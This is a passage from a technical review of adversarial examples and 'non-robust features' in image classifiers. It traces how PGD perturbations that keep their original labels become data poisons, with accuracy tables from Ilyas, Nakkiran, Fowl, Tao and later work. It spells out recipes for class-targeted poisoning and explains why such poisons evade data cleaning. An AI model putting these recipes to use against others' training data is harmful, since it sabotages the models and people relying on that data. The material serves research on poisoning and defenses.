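*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed this restriction with a second proof. It allows any data distribution, any budget, any training time and an ordinary one-step gradient attack, but it requires the number of hidden units to grow at least as fast as d². In a network this wide, each parameter hardly moves from its starting value during training, so the network's behaviour is almost linear and much easier to calculate.

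The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder that matters less as the input dimension d grows. Images similar to the one under attack get more weight. With random targets, the second network classifies an input z the same way as the first if three conditions hold. The first two are that z is far enough from the decision boundary of a simplified version of each network, and the third is that the simplified versions classify z the same way. Increasing d always makes the conditions easier to meet, whereas a larger perturbation budget, more images or longer training eventually stop helping. The width requirement seems stricter than necessary, since 100 hidden units were enough in an experiment with 100-dimensional data.

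Both proofs cover only two classes and a single hidden layer. In the proofs, the features in the perturbations are the training images themselves, while deep networks are thought to respond to more abstract patterns. The proofs also show only that the second network agrees with the first, not that either is correct. In an experiment in the earlier paper, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on images of pure noise with random labels. They then perturbed fresh noise images to fool that network and trained a second network on the results. With 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 perturbed images, the second network reproduced about 99% of the original labels. Those labels were random, so the perturbations had transmitted what the first network memorised.

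### Objections to the definition

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, tested the definition on linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. For these, usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that grows with the budget. Goh examined features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 and found that the fine-grained ones were less robust and less useful. None of the basic features was clearly useful and non-robust. However, Goh could construct such features by combining many weak, non-robust features, as the average of the 400 small coordinates does, or by mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one.

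Mixtures of coordinates are a problem for the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. If we add to the 401 numbers a coordinate u that is unrelated to the class and has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the sum x₁ + 10u, scaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.57. An adversary with a budget of 0.4 can change 10u by 4 and lower the usefulness to about −2.5. The sum therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although everything it reveals about the class comes from the robust coordinate x₁.

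Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows features that mix a useful part with a useless one, but reply that their experiment rules these out as an explanation. In a shifted-target set, the attack would reverse only the useless part, and the useful part would still indicate the original class. A network trained on this set would associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on clean images, whereas the networks in the experiment succeeded on them. This defends the experimental result well, but it means the experiment supports a narrower idea than the one they defined. They call a more precise definition an important direction for future work.

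Nakkiran's more fundamental objection is that the definition is vacuous, because under it every data distribution has non-robust features, and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with identical values on all the data. In the example, x₁ is always exactly 1 or −1 on clean data. A new feature could equal x₁ at those two values and −x₁ everywhere else. It would be exactly as useful as x₁, but the slightest change to x₁ would reverse it. Usefulness depends only on images that occur in the data, while robustness also depends on the feature's values at nearby points that may never occur, and the definition doesn't restrict those values. Whether a distribution has non-robust features therefore depends on which functions count as features.

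Engstrom and colleagues' published reply to Nakkiran does not address this criticism. Elsewhere in the same discussion, they concede part of it by saying that a distribution may contain non-robust features that only certain architectures can learn. The shifted-target experiment also partly answers the criticism, because it tests whether newly trained networks learn a pattern and can use it on clean images. The artificial feature above would probably fail that test. An attack could reverse it by moving x₁ from 1 to 0.99, but a new network trained on such values would most easily learn to predict the opposite of x₁, which is usually wrong on clean images.

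Nakkiran also showed that a vulnerable classifier does not prove that the data contain non-robust features. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But once the network had fitted the training labels almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to reverse its answer on nearly every test image. Overfitting to the wrong labels caused this vulnerability, and stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier.

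Crawford and colleagues respond to such cases by restricting the term to "data features", which must be statistically related to the data distribution. They call adversarial examples that do not use data features "adversarial bugs". To tell the two apart, they train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting parameters, and measure how much the perturbation changes the four networks' average prediction. They divide this change by the typical difference in average prediction between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the prediction about as much as replacing the image with a real one of the target class would. A score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network.

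On a standard CIFAR-10 network, about 40% of successful attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 scored below 0.1, but only 0.2% did with a budget of 8/255. With larger budgets, ordinary PGD thus seems to work almost entirely through features that separately trained networks share. Results from applying random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes fit this interpretation. After these changes, the network still gave ordinary PGD examples their target label 95% of the time, but it returned to the original class for 86% of examples with perturbations built not to transfer.

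The measure makes the distinction testable but does not fully answer Nakkiran, who wanted a definition that depends on the data alone. It identifies data features by what several networks of one design have in common, and Crawford and colleagues argue that features depend on how a model processes its input as well as on the dataset. They also expect the method to fail for architectures whose performance varies widely between training runs.

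## What follows if the perturbed images keep their original labels?

A network trained on perturbed images that keep their original labels should misclassify most clean photographs in a predictable pattern. Nakkiran pointed this out in August 2019, in an addendum to the comment about perturbations that do not transfer. The addendum reports no new experiment, but derives a data poison by renaming the classes in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with shifted targets, where they had measured 43.7% accuracy.

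### The label-permutation argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Perturb every image of class y towards class y + 1 and label it y + 1. A network trained on these images tends to answer y for a clean image of class y, as Ilyas and colleagues found.
2. Class names are interchangeable to the training program. Renaming the classes throughout the training set renames the network's answers in the same way and changes nothing else.
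3. Rename each class k as k − 1. Every training label y + 1 becomes y, the original label of the image. The network's answer for a clean image of class y changes from y to y − 1.

In the CIFAR-10 class order, the network should therefore call cats birds and dogs deer.

PGD pushes each photograph of a deer towards "dog", which adds non-robust features of dogs to it. The photograph keeps its original label, "deer", so a network that learns from the perturbations associates those dog features with "deer". An ordinary photograph of a dog contains the same features, so the network classifies it as a deer.

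Nakkiran expects the method to extend to any rearrangement of the classes. The network should label a clean image of class c as whichever class the attacker perturbed towards c. To swap cats and dogs, an attacker would perturb dogs towards "cat" and cats towards "dog".

In May 2019, Feng and colleagues had already tried to control which mistakes a classifier made by training their noise generator so that a simulated victim would assign each clean image to a wrong class chosen in advance. The training images kept their correct labels. On handwritten digits, this shifted the classifier's predictions by one class 79.7% of the time. Nakkiran's argument implies that an attacker doesn't need the simulated victim, because ordinary PGD against one fixed network should have the same kind of effect.

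### Reading the 2019 scores as poisoning results

The shifted-target network of Ilyas and colleagues classified 16.2% of clean images as y + 1. The renaming changes y + 1 to y, the correct answer. A network trained on the original-label set should therefore have a clean accuracy of 16.2%, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original images.

The same conversion works for every experiment that reports both scores. The figures below are deductions from published results, not measurements of poisoned networks:

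| Perturbations | Correct class | Shifted class (y − 1) | Any other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard crafting model | 16.2% | 43.7% | 40.1% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained crafting model | 65.5% | 5.8% | 28.7% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD, ℓ2 budget of 2.5 | 27.3% | 33.2% | 39.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 40.4% | 23.7% | 35.9% |

Relying on visible content misled networks trained on the relabelled set, but it gives the right answers when the images keep their original labels. Perturbations crafted with an adversarially trained model should therefore make a weak poison, since they leave the network relying mostly on what people can see. The predicted accuracy of 65.5% is still about 30 points below normal, perhaps because the attack also moves visible features slightly towards the wrong class.

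Nakkiran's own replication implies a weaker poison than the original experiment does. With the ℓ∞ budget, the network should give the correct answer more often than the shifted one. (The perturbations built not to transfer should do less harm still, leaving accuracy above 70%.)

For Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues published only the accuracy on true labels, 64.4%. The renaming makes all of those correct answers wrong, so the poisoned network's accuracy could be at most 35.6%.

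### Does renaming the classes really change nothing?

For the networks in these experiments, the renaming step makes almost no mathematical difference. The usual loss depends only on the probability the network gives the labelled class, and all the output units' starting weights are drawn at random from the same distribution. Suppose two training runs use the same images in the same order, one with labels y + 1 and the other with labels y. If the second run starts with the first run's weights, but with the output units rearranged to match its labels, every update is the same and the final networks differ only in the names of their outputs. Real runs start from unrelated random weights, so their scores should agree on average but not exactly.

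The step would fail if training used the meaning of the class names. For example, a loss might penalise confusing a cat with a dog less than confusing a cat with a ship. A network might also start from weights that already recognise the ten classes, which would make correct labels easier to learn than shifted ones. Nakkiran's argument applies to victims that train from scratch with an ordinary loss.

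The predicted scores also depend on the training settings. Ilyas and colleagues chose from 24 combinations of settings, and their choice for the shifted-target CIFAR-10 set had no data augmentation, although they used augmentation for the random-target set. A victim would choose settings independently and would normally augment the images. If Ilyas and colleagues picked the combination with the highest clean accuracy, they also picked the one most favorable to the poison's intended mistake. The 43.7% may therefore overstate how often the poison would cause that mistake in an ordinary victim's model.

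### The 401-number example with original labels

The artificial data from the previous section have one large coordinate, x₁, that matches the label 90% of the time, and 400 small coordinates that are each weakly predictive. They show what the best possible classifier would learn from perturbed examples that keep their original labels.

With shifted targets, the attack changes the mean of the small coordinates from 0.2y to −0.2y, while the label stays y. Writing A for their average, the best classifier for this set computes the log-odds in favour of +1 as

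2.2 · x₁ − 160 · A

The classifier has learned the right sign for the large coordinate and the wrong sign for the small ones. On a typical clean image of class +1, the total is 2.2 − 32 = −29.8, which is 3.7 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. The classifier gets about one clean image in 11,000 right, an accuracy of 0.009%. With two classes, relabelling swaps the labels, so the classifier trained on the relabelled version makes the opposite predictions and its error rate is also 0.009%.

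When the target t is random, the small coordinates have mean 0.2t. Since t is unrelated to the original label y, these coordinates contain no information about y. The best classifier ignores them and uses the large coordinate, which is right 90% of the time.

| | Original data | Shifted targets, original labels | Random targets, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the large coordinate with the label | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
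| Correlation of the small coordinates' average with the label | 0.97 | −0.97 | 0 |
| Accuracy on new images perturbed in the same way | 99.998% | 99.998% | 90% |
| Clean accuracy | 99.998% | 0.009% | 90% |

Random targets thus remove the non-robust features as a source of information, whereas shifted targets turn them against the classifier.

The collapse with shifted targets depends on the large coordinate being unreliable. The visible content of photographs is much more reliable, so a training set that keeps the original labels still contains what a network needs to learn the right rule. The poison works only if the network learns to rely on the perturbations more than on the visible content, as the scores Ilyas and colleagues reported suggest it does.

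Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, analyse a similar model in which the balance between the two kinds of feature can vary. It has one robust feature with mean y and d non-robust features with mean ηy, where η is small, and all of them have the same random noise. The attacker moves each non-robust feature by 2η, so that its mean becomes −ηy, and leaves the label alone. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best classifier for the poisoned data has a clean accuracy of

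Φ( (1 − u) / √(1 + u) ), where u = dη²

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Without the poison, the accuracy would be Φ(√(1 + u)). The quantity u compares the evidence in all the non-robust features with the evidence in the robust one.

Tao and colleagues illustrate the model with η = 0.01. With 2,500 non-robust features, the poison lowers accuracy modestly, from 87% to 75%. With 10,000, the two kinds of evidence are equal, and accuracy falls from 92% to 50%, the level of random guessing. With 40,000, it falls from 99% to 9%. The same attack can therefore cause mild damage or near-total reversal, depending on how much the non-robust features contribute to ordinary classification.

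### Why the target has to depend on the class

Random targets gave higher accuracy than shifted targets in the 2019 experiment, but they should make a much worse poison. Nakkiran's argument does not cover random targets, because no renaming of the classes turns random labels back into the original ones. If CIFAR-10 images are perturbed toward random targets and keep their original labels, a photograph with added cat features is equally likely to have any of the ten labels. Even if the attacker never draws an image's own class, cat features rule out only the label "cat", whereas with a fixed shift they determine the label.

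Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, tested this with original labels and five rules for choosing the target:

- a random class;
- the class that the crafting model considered least likely for the image;
- the wrong class that it considered most likely;
- the next class in a fixed cycle;
- a fixed partner class, so that the classes swap in pairs.

Of the five rules, only the cycle and the pairwise swap poisoned the victim, reducing its accuracy under attack from about 50% to between 30% and 35%. Wang and colleagues conclude that all images of one class need the same target and that different classes need different targets. The least-likely and most-likely rules failed even though they probably send many images of a class to the same target, since a cat is more easily confused with a dog than with a ship.

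This experiment supports the principle only indirectly. Wang and colleagues wanted to defeat adversarial training, so they adversarially trained both the victim models and the model that crafted the perturbations, and they set the perturbation budget at 32/255, four times the usual size. Such perturbations work through robust features. No published work seems to compare random and fixed targets under ordinary training with perturbations from a standard model.

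Untargeted attacks fall between the two cases, because the new class depends on the image, the crafting model and the random starting point. If the crafting model classifies most perturbed dogs as cats and most perturbed ships as aeroplanes, the effect should resemble that of fixed targets. If images from many classes end up in the same few wrong classes, the added features are little help in predicting the label. Fowl and colleagues suggest that this is why their untargeted poisons were much weaker than their targeted ones on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They also found that the strength of untargeted poisons varied with the random start, and suspect that the start affects which classes the images move towards.

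An attack can be good at fooling networks and still be a poor poison. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared a 250-step targeted PGD attack with one that combined recolouring, slight spatial distortion and PGD. Both fooled four separately trained networks about 91% to 92% of the time on average. Yet networks trained on images from the first attack had 8.2% accuracy on clean images, while those trained on images from the second had 80.0%. An inconsistent choice of wrong classes could explain the difference, but the two attacks also alter images in different ways, so the comparison can't show that this is the cause.

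The perturbations themselves provide more direct evidence that they are linked to labels. When Feng and colleagues gave their trained classifiers only the noise, the classifiers recovered the correct label 73% to 95% of the time across three datasets. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu (2021) found that the perturbations of several availability poisons are almost linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of pixel values is nearly enough to identify each one's label. Yu then generated artificial perturbations with this property, and they were as powerful as the carefully optimised ones.

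Yu's result also means that low accuracy alone doesn't prove the feature explanation. Any faint pattern that reliably accompanies a label may distract a network from the visible content, even if the pattern has nothing to do with another class. Nakkiran's argument implies, more specifically, that the network will mistake dogs for deer and cats for birds. A meaningless pattern would give no reason to expect those particular mistakes, so they are a better test of the feature explanation than the drop in accuracy.

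### Unperturbed images and unmoved classes

Nakkiran assumes that the attacker changes every training image, and the 401-number example suggests that this assumption matters a lot. Suppose the attacker uses shifted targets with original labels but leaves some images clean. The small coordinates then point to the correct label on the clean images and to the wrong one on the rest. If fewer than 10% of the images are clean, the small coordinates are wrong more than 90% of the time, so predicting the opposite of what they indicate is more reliable than using the large coordinate. The best classifier therefore still fails on clean test images. Once more than 10% of the training images are clean, the large coordinate is more reliable, and accuracy on clean test images jumps to 90%.

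Real networks need not switch so abruptly, but a small share of clean images helps them too. Fowl and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one-tenth of the images were clean and the rest poisoned. Accuracy on clean test images was 85.3%, compared with 82.3% when they trained on the clean tenth alone. The poisoned images no longer ruined the network, but they added little to what it learned from the clean ones.

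To lower accuracy on every class, the attacker must choose a permutation that moves every class. Fowl and colleagues therefore require one "with no fixed points", and on CIFAR-10 they perturbed each class towards the one three places later in the label order. An attacker who only swaps cats and dogs leaves the other eight classes alone, so even if the swap works perfectly, the network can still classify about 80% of the test images correctly.

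For the eight classes that stay in place, the attacker should leave the images unmodified. Perturbing images further towards their own class can lower clean accuracy, even though it strengthens features that already match the label. When Tao and colleagues did this to all of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 61.4%. A possible explanation, based on their model, is that the classifier learns to rely too heavily on features that are exaggerated in the training images and much fainter in clean ones. Perturbing each class towards a fixed wrong class reduced clean accuracy much further, to 15.7%.

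### Why the poisoned set looks harmless

Anyone who looked through the relabelled sets of 2019 would reject them at once, because the labels don't match the pictures. In the original-label set, a picture of a dog is labelled "dog", and the perturbation is too faint to notice.

Checking the labels more carefully does not help. Tao and colleagues point out that the usual data-cleaning methods look for mislabelled examples, and these examples are correctly labelled. If the victim paid experts to relabel every image, they would assign the same labels and the poison would remain. Even if the victim could detect the perturbations, discarding every perturbed image would discard the whole training set.

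Validating on held-back data gives false reassurance, because those images contain the same kind of perturbations. In the 401-number example, the poisoned classifier is 99.998% accurate on new perturbed images, the same accuracy a normal classifier has on normal data. Its failure shows only on images from another source.

A classifier trained on clean data could also expose the poison, because it would assign many of the perturbed images to their target classes instead of their labelled ones. The victim could then replace the labels with that classifier's predictions, which would turn the poison back into something like the relabelled set of Ilyas and colleagues. But Fowl and colleagues note that the victim would need the crafting model to correct the labels, and training that model requires the unpoisoned data.

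## Did poisons built this way behave as the experiment predicts?

Poisons built this way behaved as the experiment predicts. In 2021, Fowl and colleagues trained networks on adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images with their original labels, and accuracy on clean images fell from about 95% to about 6%, which is worse than guessing. The networks' mistakes matched the pattern of the attack, as Nakkiran's label-permutation argument predicts. Tao and colleagues built the same kind of poison at about the same time and also found a large drop in accuracy.

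### The 2021 experiment

Fowl and colleagues avoided the two-level optimisation problem by replacing the victim's changing parameters with the fixed parameters θ* of a crafting model that had already finished training:

maximise over δ the sum over i of L(θ*, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

This is an ordinary adversarial attack on every training image. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the clean images with their correct labels, then fix its parameters. This is the crafting model.
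2. Perturb every training image with 250 steps of PGD against the crafting model, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.
3. Keep the original labels.
4. Train a victim model from random parameters on the perturbed images, and measure its clean accuracy.

The formula describes the untargeted version. The class-targeted version gives each original class one fixed wrong class as its target. Fowl and colleagues also applied data augmentation during the attack and computed the gradients through it, so that the perturbations would survive a victim's augmentation. The precaution made little difference in a test with a different optimiser, where leaving it out raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy only from 6.2% to 7.0%.

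The untargeted poison worked on all five architectures they tried:

| Victim model | Clean training data | Poison, budget 4/255 | Poison, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.24% | 52.97% | 10.98% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 6.25% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.68% | 41.06% | 7.03% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.90% | 42.91% | 7.16% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.31% | 33.99% | 6.11% |

The class-targeted poison was about as strong, leaving ResNet-18 with 7.25%.

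In *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons*, an earlier workshop version of the same work, Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) also varied the crafting model. They made poisons with five networks and tested each poison on the five victims. Clean accuracy ranged from 6.1% to 23.8% over the 25 combinations. VGG19 produced the weakest poisons for most victims, but even those lowered accuracy by at least 70 percentage points. The poisons therefore work even when the crafting model and the victim have different designs.

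On ImageNet, class-targeted perturbations reduced ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while untargeted ones reduced it only to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues attribute the gap to untargeted attacks choosing wrong classes inconsistently when there are 1,000 classes. They released a poisoned copy of the dataset, ImageNet-P, so that others could study how well the poisoning protects data.

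The untargeted scores make the method look somewhat better than it typically is because, according to an appendix, they come from one of the better-performing sets of poisons. The margins reported with the scores are small (0.17 percentage points for ResNet-18), but they don't measure how much accuracy would vary between separately crafted sets.

### Why low accuracy is not enough

A fall to 6% shows that the poison works, but it could work for several reasons. One is that any change to the training images may make them too different from the clean test images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell suggested that adversarial examples might lie off the surface that natural images form, and a network trained only on adversarial examples might therefore do poorly on natural images.

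Fowl and colleagues tested this with random noise of the same maximum size. Random noise also moves images away from natural ones, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the noisy images had a clean accuracy of 90.52%. So neither the size of the change nor the mere fact that the images are unnatural can explain the collapse.

The noise in this control was unrelated to the labels. Tao and colleagues instead drew one random pattern for each class and added it to every image of that class. With a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy fell to 10.12%, about the level of random guessing. The patterns came from a random number generator, so they contained no features of any class. A network could still fit the training set by recognising the ten patterns, but this would not help it classify clean images, which lack them.

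Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise, which does not aim at a wrong class either, left about 19.9% accuracy in Fowl and colleagues' comparison. (Two other methods did less well. TensorClog, which tries to make the victim's training gradients vanish, left 84.2%, and a method that aligns those gradients with the attacker's goal left 36.8%.)

Low accuracy is therefore to be expected whether the perturbations are arbitrary codes for the labels or features of other classes.

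The exact score is a first hint about which explanation is right. A network that had learned only arbitrary codes should give answers unrelated to the true class of a clean image, so it should score about 10%, as Tao and colleagues' network did. With the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, chance would move that score by only about 0.3 percentage points, so 6.25% is much too low to be chance. To score that low, a network must respond to something that indicates the true class and then give a different answer. Four of the five architectures scored clearly below 10%, but VGG19 did not.

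Fowl and colleagues also checked whether the victim model, a ResNet-18, had learned its training set. It correctly classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations, which was almost the same as its accuracy on the test set.

This rules out failed training. It also rules out ordinary overfitting, because the originals differ from the training images only by barely visible perturbations. Fowl and colleagues describe the clean images as having become adversarial examples for the poisoned network. The test is less useful for telling whether the network learned features or arbitrary codes, since a network that depended on random patterns would also fail without them.

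### Which wrong answers the poisoned network gives

The class-targeted attack used PGD to perturb each image towards the class three places later in the CIFAR-10 order (aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), so it perturbed cats towards "frog". If the feature explanation is right, the poisoned network should classify an ordinary frog as a cat, an ordinary truck as a frog and an ordinary cat as an aeroplane.

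Fowl and colleagues compared the crafting model's predictions for the perturbed images with the victim's predictions for clean test images, and found that the pattern of the victim's mistakes matched the attack. This is much stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy, because a badly trained network would be more likely to confuse cats with dogs than with aeroplanes. The attacker chose the three-place shift arbitrarily, and it appears nowhere in the training labels, so the victim could have learned it only from the perturbations.

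Fowl and colleagues show this result as a pair of heatmaps rather than a single percentage, so it cannot be compared directly with the prediction from the 2019 scores that 43.7% of clean images should receive the shifted class.

Attacks with other goals give some further support. One, which Fowl and colleagues call feature explosion, makes the values in the crafting model's feature layer as large as possible without aiming at another class. It left ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 83.3%. Another raised the score of the class that the crafting model ranked second, and it left clean accuracy at 48.4% for ResNet-18 but only 19.3% for GoogLeNet. These attacks may also differ in how reliably they fool a network, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that poisoning works better with a fixed target for each class than with whichever wrong class is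 closest.

### Relabelling the same images

If the poisoned images contain useful features but have the wrong labels, correcting the labels should make the images useful again. Fowl and colleagues tested this on the untargeted poison by replacing each label with the crafting model's prediction for the perturbed image, without changing any pixels.

The experiments used two kinds of label. A hard label names only the crafting model's most probable class, while a soft label gives the model's probabilities for all ten classes.

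| Victim model | Original labels | Hard labels from the crafting model | Soft labels from the crafting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 10.98% | 74.95% | 75.88% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.25% | 78.98% | 75.69% |
| GoogLeNet | 7.03% | 77.72% | 73.57% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.16% | 78.55% | 70.26% |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.11% | 74.33% | 69.46% |

Networks trained on the same pictures reached 6% accuracy on clean photographs when the labels looked right to people and 79% when the labels looked wrong. Arbitrary codes could not explain this difference, because clean photographs do not contain them. A network can learn a code under any set of labels, but changing the labels would not help it classify photographs without the code.

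Relabelling a class-targeted poison would only rename the classes, so it would add little to the confusion test. An untargeted attack, however, may make a model classify one dog as a cat and another as a horse. Relabelling then changes which images are grouped together, so the result is separate evidence.

The 79% is also higher than the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with random targets, their best score on CIFAR-10 with perturbed images. Fowl and colleagues used a larger perturbation budget and more PGD steps, which probably helped. Their attack was also untargeted, so it could follow whichever direction raised the loss fastest instead of pushing every image towards a randomly chosen class. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the larger budget and extra steps from the effect of the untargeted attack.

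Two results count against the objection that the new network could have learned from the crafting model's labels without learning from the perturbations. A network can learn a good deal by imitating another network's answers. Soft labels contain more information about the crafting model than hard ones, so they should have given better results if the objection were right, but they gave worse results on four of the five architectures. Fowl and colleagues also had the crafting model label photographs of house numbers, and networks trained on those did much worse on CIFAR-10.

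The interpretation of these results changed between the workshop and published versions. The workshop abstract describes learning from adversarial examples as useless for classifying clean ones, and separately reports that relabelling the adversarial examples makes them poor poisons. The published abstract drops the first claim and emphasises that relabelled adversarial examples "remain effective for training". This description fits the relabelling test better, because the images are useless only with their original labels.

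### Learning to recognise cats without seeing one

The relabelled images still included photographs of all ten classes, so a network might in principle have learned what cats look like from the cat photographs, even though they had other labels. Fowl and colleagues therefore removed every cat photograph from a relabelled, class-targeted set and trained a new network on the rest.

Under the three-place shift, the only training images labelled "cat" were now aeroplanes that PGD had perturbed towards "cat". They still looked like aeroplanes to a person, but the network recognised cats in the clean test images.

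The visible content of the training set cannot explain this result. A network that learned from the visible aeroplanes would label clean aeroplanes "cat" without becoming any better at recognising cats. The information about cats must have come through the perturbations. The crafting model had learned it from its clean training photographs, which included cats.

The same test shows that the network had also learned from the visible content of the images. Only cats had "frog" as their target, so removing them left the new network with no images labelled "frog". It failed to recognise clean frogs and tended to call them trucks. The frog photographs in its training set had been perturbed towards "truck" and labelled "truck". Without a competing association between frog features and "frog", the network apparently relied on what the frogs looked like.

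This agrees with the 2019 measurements, in which the shifted-target network had also learned both kinds of feature.

### Comparison with the accuracy deduced from the 2019 results

Fowl and colleagues measured 6.25%, well below the 16.2% deduced from the 2019 scores and the 40.4% deduced from Nakkiran's replication with an ℓ∞ budget.

Much of the difference seems to come from the number of PGD steps. Fowl and colleagues repeated the experiment with shorter attacks and the same budget, and also tried a single-step attack. The table puts their results for ResNet-18 next to the others:

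| Perturbations | Budget | Steps | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues, single-step attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1 | 76.4% |
| Nakkiran, deduced | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 40.4% |
| Fowl and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 50 | 16.53% |
| Fowl and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100 | 9.87% |
| Tao and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100 | 15.70% |
| Fowl and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 250 | 6.25% |
| Fowl and colleagues | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 250 | 40.14% |
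| Ilyas and colleagues, deduced | ℓ2, 0.5 | 100 | 16.2% |

At a budget of 8/255, accuracy falls steadily as the attack takes more steps, and Nakkiran's ten-step result lies between the single-step and 50-step results. A likely reason is that PGD changes the crafting model's prediction within a few steps, and further steps within the same budget make the model more confident in the wrong class. This should strengthen that class's features in the image.

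The trend also fits both halves of the 2019 prediction. If longer attacks add more features of the wrong class, they should lower accuracy with the original labels and raise it with the new ones. Fowl and colleagues' 250-step attack gave 6% accuracy with the original labels, compared with 16% in the 2019 experiment, and 79% with the new labels, compared with 44%. The second comparison is rough because they relabelled an untargeted set, while the 44% comes from shifted targets.

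Attack strength does not explain every difference in the table. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 0.87, above the 2019 limit of 0.5. Fowl and colleagues also used more than twice as many steps. Their 4/255 poison should therefore have been stronger, yet it left models with 40% accuracy, compared with the 16% deduced from the 2019 experiment.

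The ℓ2 norm may suit the attack better, since it allows large changes to the pixels that matter most. The training settings Ilyas and colleagues chose may also matter. The deduced 16.2% is therefore a good guide to the direction of the effect but not to its size in other experiments.

### Replications from 2021 to 2026

Tao and colleagues provide the closest independent replication. They built the class-targeted poison with 100 PGD steps and measured the fall to 15.7%. They credit the idea to Nakkiran's addendum and say nobody had explored it further. Fowl and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues for the existence of non-robust features, but the June 2021 version of their paper does not cite Nakkiran's comment.

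Tao and colleagues also tested the poison at the original 2019 budget, an ℓ2 size of 0.5, with VGG-16 as the crafting model. Clean accuracy again dropped sharply, though less than with poisons that added one shared pattern to all images of a class. The poisons transferred to VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, but the random class patterns, which had been very effective elsewhere, did not work on DenseNet-121. Tao and colleagues suggest that this architecture is less prone to learning simple random patterns. The adversarial perturbations did lower its accuracy, which is some evidence that they work differently from arbitrary patterns.

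One of their variants used a single perturbation for each class, computed to push all images of that class towards the target. It did about as well as Fowl and colleagues' method under an ℓ∞ budget, and it matched Feng and colleagues' earlier method with far less computation. Feng and colleagues' method took over 190 times as long as the ordinary class-targeted attack, most of whose running time went into training the crafting model. These results support Nakkiran's implication that a poisoner doesn't need to simulate a victim.

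The poison can also disrupt training on images without class labels. Tao and colleagues trained networks to predict whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a common way to learn general features from unlabelled photographs. They perturbed the training images with the same family of attacks, treating the four angles as the classes. The networks learned much poorer features, as measured by training a simple classifier on those features with clean data.

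In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, including several of the 2021 researchers, found that the score also depends on when the victim stops training. A leading poison of this type was seven times less effective if training ended at the eighth pass through the data. The 6% figures are for networks at the end of a full training run, and a network may classify clean images much better earlier in training.

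The method is still a standard baseline, often under the name "targeted adversarial poisoning". Both *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) include it. The most recent comparison, in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026), tested 13 poisons on a ResNet-18 with no defence. Targeted adversarial poisoning was the weakest, leaving 31.4% accuracy with a margin of 5.4 percentage points. Error-minimising noise left 18.3%, reversing the order Fowl and colleagues had found.

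A poison that leaves 31% accuracy still does great damage. A shorter attack could account for much of the change, since cutting PGD from 250 steps to 50 weakened the 2021 poison by about ten points. The strongest poison in the 2026 comparison was self-ensemble protection, which left 9.4% accuracy. This 2022 method also computes its perturbations from networks trained on clean data, but it combines several versions of one network, saved at different points during training, rather than using only the finished network.

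## When do such poisons fail, and does the feature account explain why?

The poison largely fails if the attacker crafts it with a robust model, or if the victim uses adversarial training, mixes in clean images or heavily compresses the training images. On the feature account, the poison works by attaching non-robust features to the wrong label, which explains most of these failures. But several of the victim's defenses also defeat poisons made of arbitrary patterns, so the success of those defenses is weaker evidence for the account than it seems.

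### Crafting the poison with a robust model

If these poisons depend on non-robust features, an adversarially trained crafting model should produce weak ones, as the 2019 scores also suggest. Fowl and colleagues tested this by repeating their attack with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 crafting model. The five victim architectures reached between 77.7% and 85.6% clean accuracy, compared with 6% to 11% when the poison came from the standard crafting model.

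The perturbations still lowered the victim models' accuracy by 7 to 15 points, less than the 30 or so deduced from the 2019 control. Wang and colleagues' poisons also came from a robust model and did substantial damage, but their much larger perturbation budget allowed changes to robust features.

The test doesn't fully rule out that the perturbations act as arbitrary codes for the labels. Attacks on a robust model may produce patterns that vary more from image to image, which would make them harder to learn as a code.

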